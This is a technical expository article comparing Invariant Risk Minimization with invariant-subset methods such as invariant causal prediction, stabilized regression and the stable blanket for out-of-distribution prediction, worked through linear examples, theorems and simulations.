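# Invariant Risk Minimization and invariant subsets of variables: when the two give different predictors

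## Predicting in environments the training data do not cover

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a method for training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new source. An older statistical approach has the same aim, but it selects variables, keeping only inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same across sources. Both are methods for out-of-distribution generalization, which means prediction on data unlike the training data. Both rely on the observation that a causal relation tends to survive changes elsewhere in the system, while a mere correlation may not. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who had made it by 1943. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a statistical test on subsets of variables.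 Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, then extended it to learned functions of the inputs, such as those a neural network computes. The two approaches often give the same predictor, but in some problems they do not.

### Environments and causes

An environment is one setting in which data are collected, such as a hospital, a country, a year, or an experiment with one condition changed. Each environment has its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. Bühlmann gives two examples, data from ten countries and an economic series cut into blocks of consecutive time points. People will later use the predictor in a larger class of environments, which includes all the other countries and all future blocks.

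Having several environments helps because the differences between them can show which correlations may fail elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with a green pasture in the background of 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. Green predicts "cow" well in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which suggests that it may not hold on a beach. Shuffling the two collections together hides this variation.

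To reason about which relations ought to vary, one needs a model of how the data arise. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, that compute the variable from some of the others plus independent random noise. The variables that enter an equation directly are the parents, or direct causes, of the variable it produces. An arrow from each parent to its variable turns the list into a graph, which must contain no loops. A made-up farming district might have this one:

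rainfall → yield ← fertilizer

yield → grain price → bread price

In this example, the outcome Y is yield. Its parents are rainfall and fertilizer. Its only child is the grain price, and its descendants, the variables reachable from it by following the arrows, are the grain price and the bread price.

An intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more of the equations and leaving the others unchanged. For example, a government that fixes the grain price replaces the price equation with a constant, and a drought changes the equation for rainfall. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) represent this with an extra node E, which has an arrow to every variable whose equation may change between environments and no arrow to Y.

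Because no environment changes the equation for yield, the distribution of yield given both rainfall and fertilizer is the same in every environment. The distribution of yield given the grain price changes when the government fixes the price, because the price then carries no information about the harvest. The distribution of yield given only some of its parents can also change. If farmers in one district double their fertilizer, the distribution of yield given rainfall alone shifts there, even though rainfall is a cause of yield.

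All of this assumes that no environment intervenes on Y itself, a condition that Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, calls modularity. Arjovsky and colleagues relax it slightly by letting the variance of the noise in Y change within a finite range, as long as the mean of Y given its parents stays the same. Under either version, the analyst does not need to know which equations changed. Peters and colleagues require only that the data come sorted into blocks.

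### The worst case as a target

Write R(f, e) for the expected loss of a predictor f in environment e. The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk of f is its worst expected loss:

OOD risk of f = the maximum of R(f, e) over all environments e that may occur

The maximum is taken over environments that include unseen and even hypothetical ones, so it depends on which environments are allowed. If interventions could change the equation for Y arbitrarily, no predictor would be reliable in all of them. Some assumption must therefore limit the set of environments, and the training data cannot fully confirm it. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) point out that one can test whether a relation is stable across the training environments but not whether it will remain stable in a new one. They doubt that much can be said about new environments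 without such an assumption.

The class of environments can also be small. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) include only environments whose second moments exceed the training average by at most γ times the difference between two training environments. At γ = 0, when no new environment is expected to be more extreme than the training average, the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case loss is least squares on the pooled data.

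In practice, using a predictor can lead to interventions on the variables it uses. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its color, both of which correlate with claims. A customer who works out the pricing rule can buy a car of another color, which lowers the premium without changing the chance of a claim.

Within a single environment the best predictor is easy to name. Fix an input value x and suppose the prediction there is the number c. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

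E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

Given X = x, the expected squared error of a prediction c is the variance of Y plus the squared difference between c and E[Y | X = x]. (The cross term is zero because Y minus its own mean averages to zero.) The variance doesn't depend on c, and the second part is zero when c = E[Y | X = x], so the conditional mean minimizes squared loss. Kühne and colleagues note that it also minimizes the log loss and the Brier score for yes-or-no outcomes. When two environments have different conditional means, they have different best predictors. A predictor that minimizes the pooled loss is a compromise between them and may not suit a third environment. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) starts from this difficulty.

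### The running example

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a small linear model that shows the problem in full, and Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still uses it to explain IRM. It has two inputs and one outcome:

- X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s.
- Y is X1 plus Gaussian noise of variance s.
- X2 is Y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The graph is X1 → Y → X2, so X1 is the parent of Y and X2 is its child. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. In the environments that may occur, the equations for X1 and X2 can change in any way, and the noise variance of Y can take any value up to some finite cap.

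Within one environment, the least-squares coefficient for a single input is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. For X1, both are s, so the coefficient is 1 in every environment. For X2, the covariance is the variance of Y, which is 2s, and the variance of X2 is 2s + 1, so the coefficient is 2s/(2s + 1).

With both inputs and coefficients a1 and a2, the prediction error has to be uncorrelated with X1 and with X2. That gives two equations:

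s = a1·s + a2·s

2s = a1·s + a2·(2s + 1)

The upper equation reduces to a1 + a2 = 1. Subtracting it from the lower one leaves s = a2·(s + 1), so a2 = s/(s + 1) and a1 = 1/(s + 1).

| Inputs | Coefficients | At s = 10 | At s = 20 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | s |
| X2 | s/(s + 1/2) | 0.952 | 0.976 | s/(s + 1/2) |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | s/(s + 1) |

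Only the regression on X1 keeps the same coefficient when the environment changes. It is also the least accurate in training, with an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The regression on both inputs has an error below 1 in each.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the pooled training data using all variables. Every variance and covariance in the two equations above is linear in s, so equal amounts of data from s = 10 and s = 20 produce the same equations as a single environment with s = 15. The pooled coefficients are therefore 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. The average training error is 15/16, compared with 15 for the predictor that uses X1 alone. The large weight on X2 is justified on the training data because X2 is close to Y there.

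If an intervention holds X2 at a constant c, the error of the pooled predictor becomes 15/16 of X1, plus the noise in Y, minus 15c/16. Its expected square is (481/256)·s + (225/256)·c². With s = 10, that is about 18.8 when c = 0, about 107 when c = 10, and close to 880 billion when c = 1,000,000, a value Arjovsky and colleagues use. The predictor that uses X1 alone has an expected squared error of 10 in each case. Because c has no limit, the pooled predictor has infinite OOD risk. So does every linear predictor except Y = X1, because if a1 differs from 1 or a2 differs from 0, setting X1 and X2 to large constants can make the error arbitrarily large.

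That verdict depends heavily on the equation for X2 changing. While it stays intact, the pooled predictor has an expected squared error of (s + 225)/256, which is lower than the X1 predictor's error of s whenever s exceeds about 0.88. At s = 100, far outside the training range, the pooled predictor's error is about 1.3 and the X1 predictor's is 100. A user who is confident that the equation for X2 will not change would be unwise to drop X2. The case for dropping it depends on which environments to expect, and the two training environments provide no evidence about that, because the equation for X2 is the same in both.

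Reweighting the training data does not help, because any mixture of the two environments behaves like one environment with s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 stays between 10/11 and 20/21. Minimizing the larger of the two training errors does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, robust objectives of this kind reduce to a weighted average of the training errors.

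More varied training environments can help, though. Pfister and colleagues study a close relative of the running example in which all the noise variances are 1 and each environment adds its own shift to X2. The pooled weight on X2 is then 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of the shift across the training environments. The weight is 1/2 without any shift and 1/100 at V = 98. Ordinary training therefore gives an unstable variable little weight if the training environments have disturbed it strongly enough. It predicts poorly when the disturbances after training are stronger than those during training.

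### Two ideas and three questions

One idea for doing better is to predict Y from only a subset of the observed variables, chosen so that the subset has the same relationship to Y in every training environment. In the running example, this means keeping X1 and discarding X2.

The other idea is to learn a function Phi of all the variables such that the same predictor on top of Phi(X) is optimal in every training environment. Phi can select a single variable, as Phi(X) = X1 does in the running example, but it can also combine variables, for example by adding or subtracting them.

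Three questions separate the methods that people have built on these ideas.

A method can condition on a subset of the variables, which Kühne and colleagues call the "subset view", or on any function of them, which they call the "function view". With d variables there are 2^d subsets, four in the running example, so a computer can check them all when d is small. There is no such finite list of functions. But subsets are of little use when no single variable means anything, as with the pixels of a photograph, and this was a large part of the motivation for IRM.

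Invariance can require the whole distribution of Y to stay the same across environments, or only its mean. Patel notes that the second requirement is strictly weaker. In the running example, the mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both training environments, but the variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so X1 passes a test for equal means but fails a test for equal distributions.

Several candidates usually pass the invariance test, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. In the running example, the empty set passes the test of means because Y averages 0 in both environments, but it is almost useless for predicting Y. Patel proves that any set with all the parents of Y and none of Y's descendants passes even the test of distributions, provided no environment intervenes on Y. Peters and colleagues keep only the variables that all accepted subsets share, a cautious rule meant for finding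 causes. Pfister and colleagues look for the accepted subsets that predict best, and IRM similarly chooses the function with the lowest training loss among those that pass. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) ranks stable subsets by the largest loss each can have when an adversary sets the changeable variables.

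## The case for choosing a stable subset of the variables

The researchers who favor subsets want a predictor that keeps working after part of the system changes, and they want to be able to name the variables it uses. Their condition concerns a set S of observed variables. Write X_S for those variables and E for the environment that a data point comes from. The set S passes the subset criterion if Y is independent of E given X_S:

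Y ⊥ E | X_S

If a subset S is stable, then once X_S is known, the environment a data point came from gives no further information about Y. Equivalently, the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all environments. Patel adds that this comparison is meaningful only for values of X_S that occur in every environment.

### Why the direct causes pass

Suppose the equation for Y computes it from its parents and some noise, and no environment changes that equation or the distribution of the noise. Then Y has the same distribution in every environment once its parents are fixed, because only the noise is still random. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models. Their result covers interventions that set other variables to constants or to random values, and it extends to interventions that change the arrows among the other variables. It requires the noise in Y to keep its distribution.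 In the running example the noise variance changes, so X1 passes there only for the mean of Y given X1.

The graph leads to the same conclusion when S is the set of parents of Y. E has only outgoing arrows, and none points to Y, so every path from E reaches Y through a parent or a child of Y. A path that enters Y through a parent carries no dependence because S contains that parent. A path that reaches Y through a child must contain a variable downstream of Y where two arrows meet, and it carries no dependence unless S contains that variable or something downstream of it. S contains neither, because no parent of Y is downstream of Y.

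The grain price in the farming example fails by the same rule, because an arrow from E and an arrow from yield meet there.

Peters and colleagues give an example from a dataset of gene activity in normal yeast cells and in yeast cells that each lack one gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more among the altered cells, so the empty set fails. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes, at least approximately.

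The argument for choosing the parents no longer holds if an unobserved variable affects both Y and one of its parents. Suppose fertilizer use differs between environments, and nobody measures soil quality, which affects both the yield and how much fertilizer farmers use. S is then unstable with or without fertilizer. If S leaves it out, the yield for given values of S changes between environments because fertilizer raises the yield. If S includes it, the same amount of fertilizer indicates different soil in different environments. Kühne and colleagues note that a graph of this shape has no stable subset, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also acknowledge that one may not exist.

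### From accepted subsets to a predictor

More often, the problem is that several subsets pass. In one variant of the running example, all noise variances are 1 and each environment adds its own shift to X2. Suppose Y also has a second child, X3, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1 and which no environment disturbs. Then all four subsets without X2 pass: the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}. If the environments also shift X1, only {X1} and {X1, X3} pass.

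Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, tests every subset at a chosen error rate α, such as 5%, and reports only the variables that all accepted subsets share. One version of the test fits a single regression of Y on X_S to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances.

Let S* be the set of causal parents, or any other set that is truly invariant. This caution lets ICP guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable it reports belongs to S*. ICP reports the intersection of all accepted subsets, so if the test accepts S*, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. A valid test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, and only that mistake can break the guarantee. Wrongly accepting another subset can only shrink the intersection. ICP therefore needs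 no correction for running 2^d tests. It also gives confidence intervals for the coefficients by taking the union of the intervals from all accepted subsets, and these hold with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The guarantee does not cover how many variables ICP will find. In the example where only X2 shifts, the four accepted subsets have no variable in common, so ICP returns the empty set. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so ICP always returns the empty set. Adding environments can only remove subsets from the accepted list, so with unlimited data the returned set can only grow or stay the same.

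That makes ICP a poor way to choose inputs for a predictor, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out. If all environments are identical, the best thing to do is to use every variable, and ICP uses none. This isn't really a criticism of ICP, whose purpose is to find causes without false claims. But prediction needs another rule, and theirs is to take the accepted subset that predicts best. Their algorithm does the following for each subset:

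1. It regresses Y on X_S using the pooled data.
2. It tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.
3. If the subset passes, it records the prediction error on held-out data from the training environments.

The method then returns the accepted subset with the lowest error. In the example, this is {X1, X3}, whether or not X1 shifts. The prediction is the average of X1 and X3, with an expected squared error of 1/2. Using X1 alone gives an error of 1, and using no variables gives an error of 2 when X1 doesn't shift.

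This rule keeps a variable that is not a cause of Y if the training data show no problem with including it. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 repetitions. When all training environments were the same, their algorithm always selected every variable. When the environments disturbed one, two or three of the non-causal variables, it dropped those in most repetitions and mostly kept the others. The algorithm can exclude only variables that shift during training, so a user who fears that another variable will shift later has to guard against that separately. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest considering the predictions of all accepted subsets together, since one of them very probably comes from the right set.

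The paper also tests the method on yeast data covering 6,170 genes, with 160 samples from normal cells and 1,479 from cells lacking one gene. For each target gene, it selects ten promising predictors and treats the normal and altered cells as two training environments. It then holds out the sample in which one of those ten genes was missing and predicts the target there. In 39 problems the missing gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did well. In 269 others the missing gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause. In these, pooled regression made more large errors than the subset method, and predicting the average did comparatively well. The subset method gave reasonable results in both groups without using information about which group a problem belonged to. Each test is a single sample, so the evidence for any one gene is weak. On a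 dataset of school results, the method did no better or worse than pooled regression, which the paper attributes to the schools not differing much.

Choosing one subset has a weakness of its own. If the test wrongly accepts an unstable subset, that subset may well be the one with the lowest training error, and the whole prediction then rests on it. Pfister and colleagues average instead. Their method, stabilized regression, fits a regression for every subset and gives each subset a score for stability and a score for prediction. Subsets that clear both cutoffs get equal weight and all others get zero:

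f(X) = the average of f_S(X_S) over the subsets S that are both stable and predictive

One way to set the cutoff for prediction is to take the best stable subset, resample the data many times, and measure how much its score varies. Other stable subsets stay in the average if their scores fall within that range. With unlimited data, only {X1, X3} would remain in the example above, so averaging and picking the best subset would give the same predictor. Averaging is meant for small samples, when one can't tell which of several subsets is the stable one. Kühne and colleagues have since adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes.

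Stabilized regression came out of a biological problem in which the goal was to identify specific variables. Pfister and colleagues had 315 measurements of 3,939 proteins in the livers of mice on low-fat or high-fat diets. They took a protein known to help make cholesterol as Y and asked which other proteins had a relation to it that held across diets and which had one that changed. This gave them a list of proteins that biologists can study further, and many of the highest-ranked ones belong to the known cholesterol pathway or a neighboring one.

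### Worst-case optimality, and its limit

The main theoretical argument for choosing a stable subset is a theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Let S be a stable subset, and let f_S be the predictor that returns the mean of Y given X_S. Consider all distributions that keep the conditional distribution of Y given X_S unchanged and have densities of a common type, but are otherwise unrestricted. The theorem states that no continuous function of all the variables has a lower worst-case squared error over these distributions than f_S.

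The proof plays the part of an opponent. Take any competing predictor f and any distribution Q in the family.

1. Build a new distribution P that keeps the joint distribution of X_S and Y from Q, but draws the remaining variables independently of both.
2. P is still in the family, because Y given X_S has not changed.
3. Under P the remaining variables are pure noise. For each fixed value of them, f is just some function of X_S, and no function of X_S beats the conditional mean f_S.
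4. So the error of f under P is at least the error of f_S under P, which equals the error of f_S under Q.

The worst-case loss of f is at least as high as that of f_S. Kühne and colleagues extend the result to every loss for which the mean is the best prediction, including the log loss for yes-or-no outcomes.

They also explain why the theorem can't rank the accepted subsets. The family of distributions depends on S, and each accepted subset is optimal for its own family. Even the empty set is optimal among distributions that keep only the overall distribution of Y the same.

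In the example with X1 and X3, the family for {X1} includes worlds in which someone fixes X3 at a constant c. There the predictor (X1 + X3)/2 has an expected squared error of 1.25 + c²/4, which is 26.25 at c = 10, while the predictor X1 still has an error of 1. The family for {X1, X3} includes worlds in which X1 and X3 are independent and Y is their average plus noise. If X1 averages 0 and X3 averages 10, each with variance 1, the predictor X1 has an error of 26 and (X1 + X3)/2 has an error of 1/2. But no intervention on the inputs could produce such a world, because X3 is a child of Y and not a cause of it. The theorem's guarantee for f_S therefore covers shifts that cannot happen, and the theorem does not identify which shifts can.

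Because the worst case is a severe standard, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors. In their model, one child of Y has a coefficient drawn at random for each environment. If the coefficients average zero, the predictor that uses only the stable subset has an expected error over new environments no higher than that of pooled regression. If the average is not zero, this is guaranteed only when the coefficients vary enough, so a child whose relationship to Y is similar in most environments may be worth keeping as a predictor.

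### The stable blanket

To rank the accepted subsets one has to fix the set of environments in advance and compare all predictors on it. Pfister and colleagues introduced a set for this purpose, the stable blanket, and Kühne and colleagues illustrate it with a graph of five inputs:

X2 → X1 → Y

X2 → Y

Y → X3

Y → X4 → X5

X2 → X4

Environments may change the equations for X1 and X4, and no others.

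Within a single environment, the best set of variables for predicting Y is its Markov blanket, the smallest set given which the other variables carry no further information about Y. It consists of the parents of Y, its children, and the other parents of those children. These other parents are included because they help in inferring Y from its children. For example, if imports and the harvest both affect the grain price, knowing the imports helps us infer the harvest from the price. In the graph above, the Markov blanket is {X1, X2, X3, X4}, which leaves out X5 because it adds no information about Y once X4 is known.

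The stable blanket excludes every child of Y that an environment intervenes on, and all descendants of those children, because their relationship to Y can change across environments. Here that removes X4 and X5. X5 is removed even though no environment changes its equation, because it carries information about Y only through X4. The stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, the remaining children, and the other parents of those children, which gives {X1, X2, X3}.

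The stable blanket always contains the parents of Y and lies inside the Markov blanket of Y. It equals the Markov blanket if no environment intervenes on any variable, and the parents if the environments intervene on every variable except Y.

Pfister and colleagues proved that no stable subset predicts better than the stable blanket on average over environments. Kühne and colleagues strengthen this by showing that, in each environment separately, no function of the variables that remain after the removal step predicts better than the stable blanket, whether or not the function corresponds to a subset. Given the stable blanket, the other remaining variables give no further information about Y. The mean of Y given all the remaining variables is therefore its mean given the stable blanket, which is the same function in every environment. No function of the remaining variables predicts better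 than this mean. In particular, the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment.

When people react to the predictor, the stable blanket isn't always better than the parents, because the choice of predictor can change which environment comes about. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket still does at least as well if people try to maximize its error, or if they try to raise (or lower) their own predicted value subject to a penalty. They also construct a case with two possible environments where it does worse. The parents have a risk of 1/4 in the first environment and 2/9 in the second, and the stable blanket has 1/4 and 0. The people affected want the average squared prediction to be small, which leads them to the second environment under the parents and the first under the stable blanket. The resulting risk is 2/9 for the parents and 1/4 for the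 stable blanket. The objective is contrived, but the example shows that a predictor can do at least as well as another in each environment and still end up with a higher risk.

A predictor could also use X4 and X5. If interventions on the children of Y are strong enough, the predictor based on the stable blanket still has the lowest worst-case risk among functions of all the variables. This does not hold for some graphs and some weaker interventions.

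### A comparison on simulated data

Kühne and colleagues simulated the five-input graph with an adversary who can perturb X1 and X4 by at most b. In the linear version, the noise in Y has variance 0.16, X3 is 1.2·Y plus noise of variance 0.25, and X4 is 1.4·Y + 0.55·X2 plus noise of variance 0.04. Predicting Y from its parents leaves an error of 0.16, which is a precision of 1/0.16 = 6.25. Each child adds its squared coefficient on Y divided by its noise variance, which is 5.76 for X3 and 49 for X4. The error is 1 divided by the total precision.

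| Predictor uses | Expected squared error, no perturbation | Error when X4 shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents: X1, X2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket: X1, X2, X3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All five variables | 0.016 | 0.35 |

Without a shift, the predictor that uses all variables has about one fifth the error of the stable blanket. A constant shift of X4 by b adds about 0.33·b² to its error, which exceeds that of the stable blanket once b passes roughly 0.45 and that of the parents once b passes roughly 0.66. An adversary who can adapt the shift to the value of Y can cause this with a smaller shift. In the experiment, the errors of the parents and the stable blanket stayed flat as b grew, while the error of the predictor with all variables rose sharply.

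The predictors had the same ordering in the nonlinear version, where neural networks learned them from 50,000 observations. The error curves of the two stable predictors were no longer perfectly flat. The increase for the parents came entirely from estimation error, because the adversary pushed the inputs into regions where the network fitted badly. About 80% of the increase for the stable blanket came instead from the adversary moving Y to values at which X3 is less informative. More training data flattened both curves but did not help the predictor that uses all variables.

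These simulations satisfy the theory's assumptions by construction, so they mainly show how large the differences between predictors can be. In the same comparison on a physical device, a tunnel with lights and sensors, the predictor that used all variables also did worst under large interventions.

### Can a child of Y belong to a stable subset?

This seems to contradict a theorem of Patel, under which the accepted sets are exactly those that contain every parent of Y and no descendant of Y. The stable blanket {X1, X2, X3} contains X3, a child of Y.

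The difference comes from Patel's assumption that, for every set containing a descendant of Y, there are two environments in which the distribution of Y given that set differs. This is false in the five-input graph, where no environment intervenes on X3 and {X1, X2, X3} is stable. Where the assumption holds, the stable blanket can't contain a descendant of Y, because the blanket is itself a stable set. It therefore contains no children of Y, so there are no other parents of children to include, and only the parents of Y remain. This agrees with the special case of Pfister and colleagues in which the environments intervene on every variable except Y.

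A separate assumption rules out sets that omit a parent of Y. It again requires that, for every such set, the relationship between Y and the variables in the set differ between two environments. This can fail even if every parent shifts. Patel gives an example in which the equation for Y saturates, so a large shift in one parent pushes Y into a range where the other parents no longer affect it.

When both assumptions hold, the rules for choosing among accepted subsets give the same predictions, because those subsets differ only in variables that add no predictive information once the parents are included. ICP's intersection is exactly the set of parents, and the most predictive accepted subset and an average over accepted subsets both give the same predictions as the parents. In simulations with eight variables and 1,000 samples, Patel found that every result the theorem predicts held in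 every run, including the acceptance of sets larger than the set of parents.

The rules choose different variables when some children of Y are undisturbed, and which choice is better depends on why they are undisturbed. If nothing can disturb X3, the stable blanket is right to include it, which halves the error in the simulation above. If the training environments merely happened not to disturb X3, the same data will lead to the same choice, but the predictor will fail if X3 is later disturbed. The data can't distinguish these cases. Kühne and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their procedure for unknown graphs, which may not recover the stable blanket even from infinite data. Choosing between the parents and the stable blanket therefore requires a judgment about whether X3 could be disturbed.

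### Auditing, measurement and gaming

Kühne and colleagues argue that a subset predictor is easier to audit, because it consists of a list of inputs and an ordinary model fitted to them. In lending or medicine, where some inputs may be forbidden, a regulator can check the list. Certifying that a learned function of all the variables does not use a forbidden one is much harder. If the model fitted to the subset is a large neural network, however, only the list is transparent.

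Choosing a subset also reduces how much data has to be collected. Once S is fixed, using the predictor requires measuring only the variables in S, whereas a function of all the variables requires measuring all of them for every prediction. This matters more for blood tests than for website clicks, which are easier to collect.

People may also game a predictor by changing an input to change the prediction without changing the outcome. A predictor that uses only the causal parents can't be gamed through the descendants of Y, and people who want a better prediction have to change something that affects the outcome. Kühne and colleagues describe a case from American credit scoring. Scores include accounts on which a person is an authorized user, who may use the card without being liable for the bill. Companies began to sell places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts for $1,000 to $2,000 each.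 This improved the buyer's record without improving their chance of repaying. By one estimate, adding a single such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category.

The company behind the FICO score announced in 2007 that it would stop using these accounts, but it gave them less weight instead after warnings that excluding them completely might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts that spouses share. Dropping the variable would have left overall accuracy about the same, but it would have made the score noticeably less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, who had the least other evidence in their favor.

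Only the parents of Y give complete protection against gaming. The stable blanket may include a child of Y because nobody is thought able to manipulate it, but authorized-user accounts probably seemed safe in that way too, before people started selling them.

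## The case for learning a stable function of all the variables

A method that selects a subset of the variables can succeed only if the right variables are among the columns of the data. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for problems in which they are not, and their main example is photographs. A cow can stand anywhere in a picture, so the same pixel can show fur in one photograph and grass in the next, and no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues assume that pixels do not cause one another and that the causal relations are between the objects in the scene, so a method has to recover those objects from all the pixels together.

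The difficulty can also arise with only a few variables. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a version of the running example in which the only recorded variables are measurements that each depend on both X1 and X2, so no subset of them isolates X1. Lopez-Paz uses an example from special relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time t between two events and about the distances x, y and z between them, but they agree on c²t² − x² − y² − z², a function of all four measurements, where c is the speed of light.

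Another complaint about subset methods is their computing time. A method that tests every combination of 30 variables has more than a billion to test. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied linear regressions in two environments with unlimited data. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of variables has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both environments. A fast general method is therefore unlikely to exist, because an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables would also solve a long list of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The task stays hard even when the data determine the stable set uniquely.

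That result covers the worst case, and Gu and colleagues also give a method that is fast under extra conditions on the variables. IRM avoids listing the subsets. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) says that IRM makes it possible to search over transformations in a continuous space. However, the optimization problem is nonconvex, so training can reach a poor solution.

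The last complaint is that noise can mislead ICP. In the running example, ICP rejects {X1}, the only input that gives a reliable predictor, because the residuals are noisier in one environment than in the other. This is a good objection to the test but a weaker one to subsets, since a subset method that compares only means accepts {X1}. Arjovsky and colleagues also object that tests give only yes-or-no answers. A test with enough data will reject a relation that is only approximately stable, whereas the solution of IRM changes smoothly with the data and should remain approximately right.

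### The function criterion

Let Phi be a function of all the inputs, which machine-learning researchers call a representation, and let w be a predictor that takes Phi(X) as its input. In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Phi everything before it. Write R_e(f) for R(f, e), the expected loss of f in environment e. Phi passes the function criterion if there is a single w that is optimal on top of Phi in every environment:

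R_e(w(Phi)) ≤ R_e(w'(Phi)) for every alternative w' and every environment e

For squared loss, the best prediction at a given value h of Phi(X) is the mean of Y there. So the best w in environment e is the function E_e[Y | Phi(X) = h], and one w can be optimal everywhere only if these functions agree:

E_e[Y | Phi(X) = h] = E_e'[Y | Phi(X) = h] for all environments e and e', wherever h occurs in both

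Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the same condition. If Y is 1 with probability q and the prediction is p, the expected loss is −q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is zero at p = q, so the best prediction is again the conditional mean. The mean of a yes-or-no outcome determines its whole distribution, so the function criterion has the same form as the subset criterion, with Phi(X) in place of X_S. For a numerical outcome, the function criterion is weaker, because only the mean has to match across environments.

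The qualification "wherever h occurs in both" leaves a gap. Suppose Phi(X) includes the camera's serial number and each environment has its own camera. Then no value of Phi(X) occurs in two environments, so Phi meets the condition even if Phi(X) has no stable relation to the target. Arjovsky and colleagues restrict w to linear functions, which closes part of the gap because a linear function that fits one range of values also makes predictions for other ranges.

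### The IRM objective

Many representations pass, including one that maps every input to zero if Y has the same mean everywhere. IRM takes the one with the lowest training loss:

minimize the sum over training environments e of R_e(w(Phi)), over Phi and w

subject to: w is optimal on top of Phi in every training environment

In the running example, Phi(X) = X1 satisfies the invariance constraint with an average training loss of 15, and the constant representation satisfies it with an average loss of 30. Phi(X) = (X1, X2) would bring the loss below 1, but it violates the constraint because the best coefficients differ between s = 10 and s = 20. The IRM solution is therefore Phi(X) = X1.

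Supporters of this approach do not see its higher training loss as a problem. Lopez-Paz argues that a system that models how the data arise may well have a higher training error than one that relies on spurious correlations.

### From the constraint to a penalty

The objective is hard to solve as it stands, because each constraint contains a minimization of its own. To test one candidate Phi, a computer would have to train the best w separately in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty:

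minimize the sum over e of [ R_e(w(Phi)) + λ · D(w, Phi, e) ]

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the training loss. The choice of D takes some care.

Suppose that w is linear and the loss is squared error. Least squares then gives the best w in environment e directly. Call it w_e. The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e, and it works badly. In the running example, take Phi(X) = (X1, c·X2), where c sets how much of X2 gets through, and w = (1, 0). This w is right when c = 0. For any other c, w_e has to undo the scaling, so it equals (1/(s + 1), s/((s + 1)·c)), and the squared distance is

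(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²)

At s = 10 the penalty is about 83 for c = 0.1, 1.7 for c = 1 and 0.83 for c = 10. It is zero only at c = 0, so training that lowers the penalty step by step will increase c and move away from the solution at c = 0. The method in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) nevertheless penalizes squared distances between the best linear predictors of different environments. On the running example that penalty has the same shape, about 0.0019·(1 + 1/c²).

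The trouble comes from the matrix inversion in the least-squares formula, and one can avoid it. A vector w is the least-squares solution exactly when it satisfies the normal equations:

E_e[Phi Phiᵀ] w = E_e[Phi Y]

Arjovsky and colleagues use the squared length of the difference between the two sides as the penalty. In the example, the left side is (s, c·s) and the right side is (s, 2c·s), so the penalty is c²s². This is a parabola in c with its minimum at c = 0, so gradient descent can minimize it easily.

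Training could still drive the penalty toward zero without making the predictor any more stable. Multiplying Phi by a small number k and dividing w by k leaves the predictions unchanged, but it scales both sides of the normal equations by k and the penalty by k². Fixing w in advance prevents this. Any invertible transformation can be moved from w into Phi without changing the predictions, so w can be set to any nonzero vector and only Phi needs to be trained. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), only the first component of Phi affects the prediction, so Phi can be a single number, the prediction itself, with w fixed at 1.

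When w is a number, the derivative of R_e(w·Phi) with respect to w at w = 1 is 2·(E_e[Phi²] − E_e[Phi Y]), which is twice the gap in the normal equations. This derivative exists for cross-entropy and other smooth losses too. Using it in place of the gap gives IRMv1:

minimize over Phi the sum over e of [ R_e(Phi) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Phi) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

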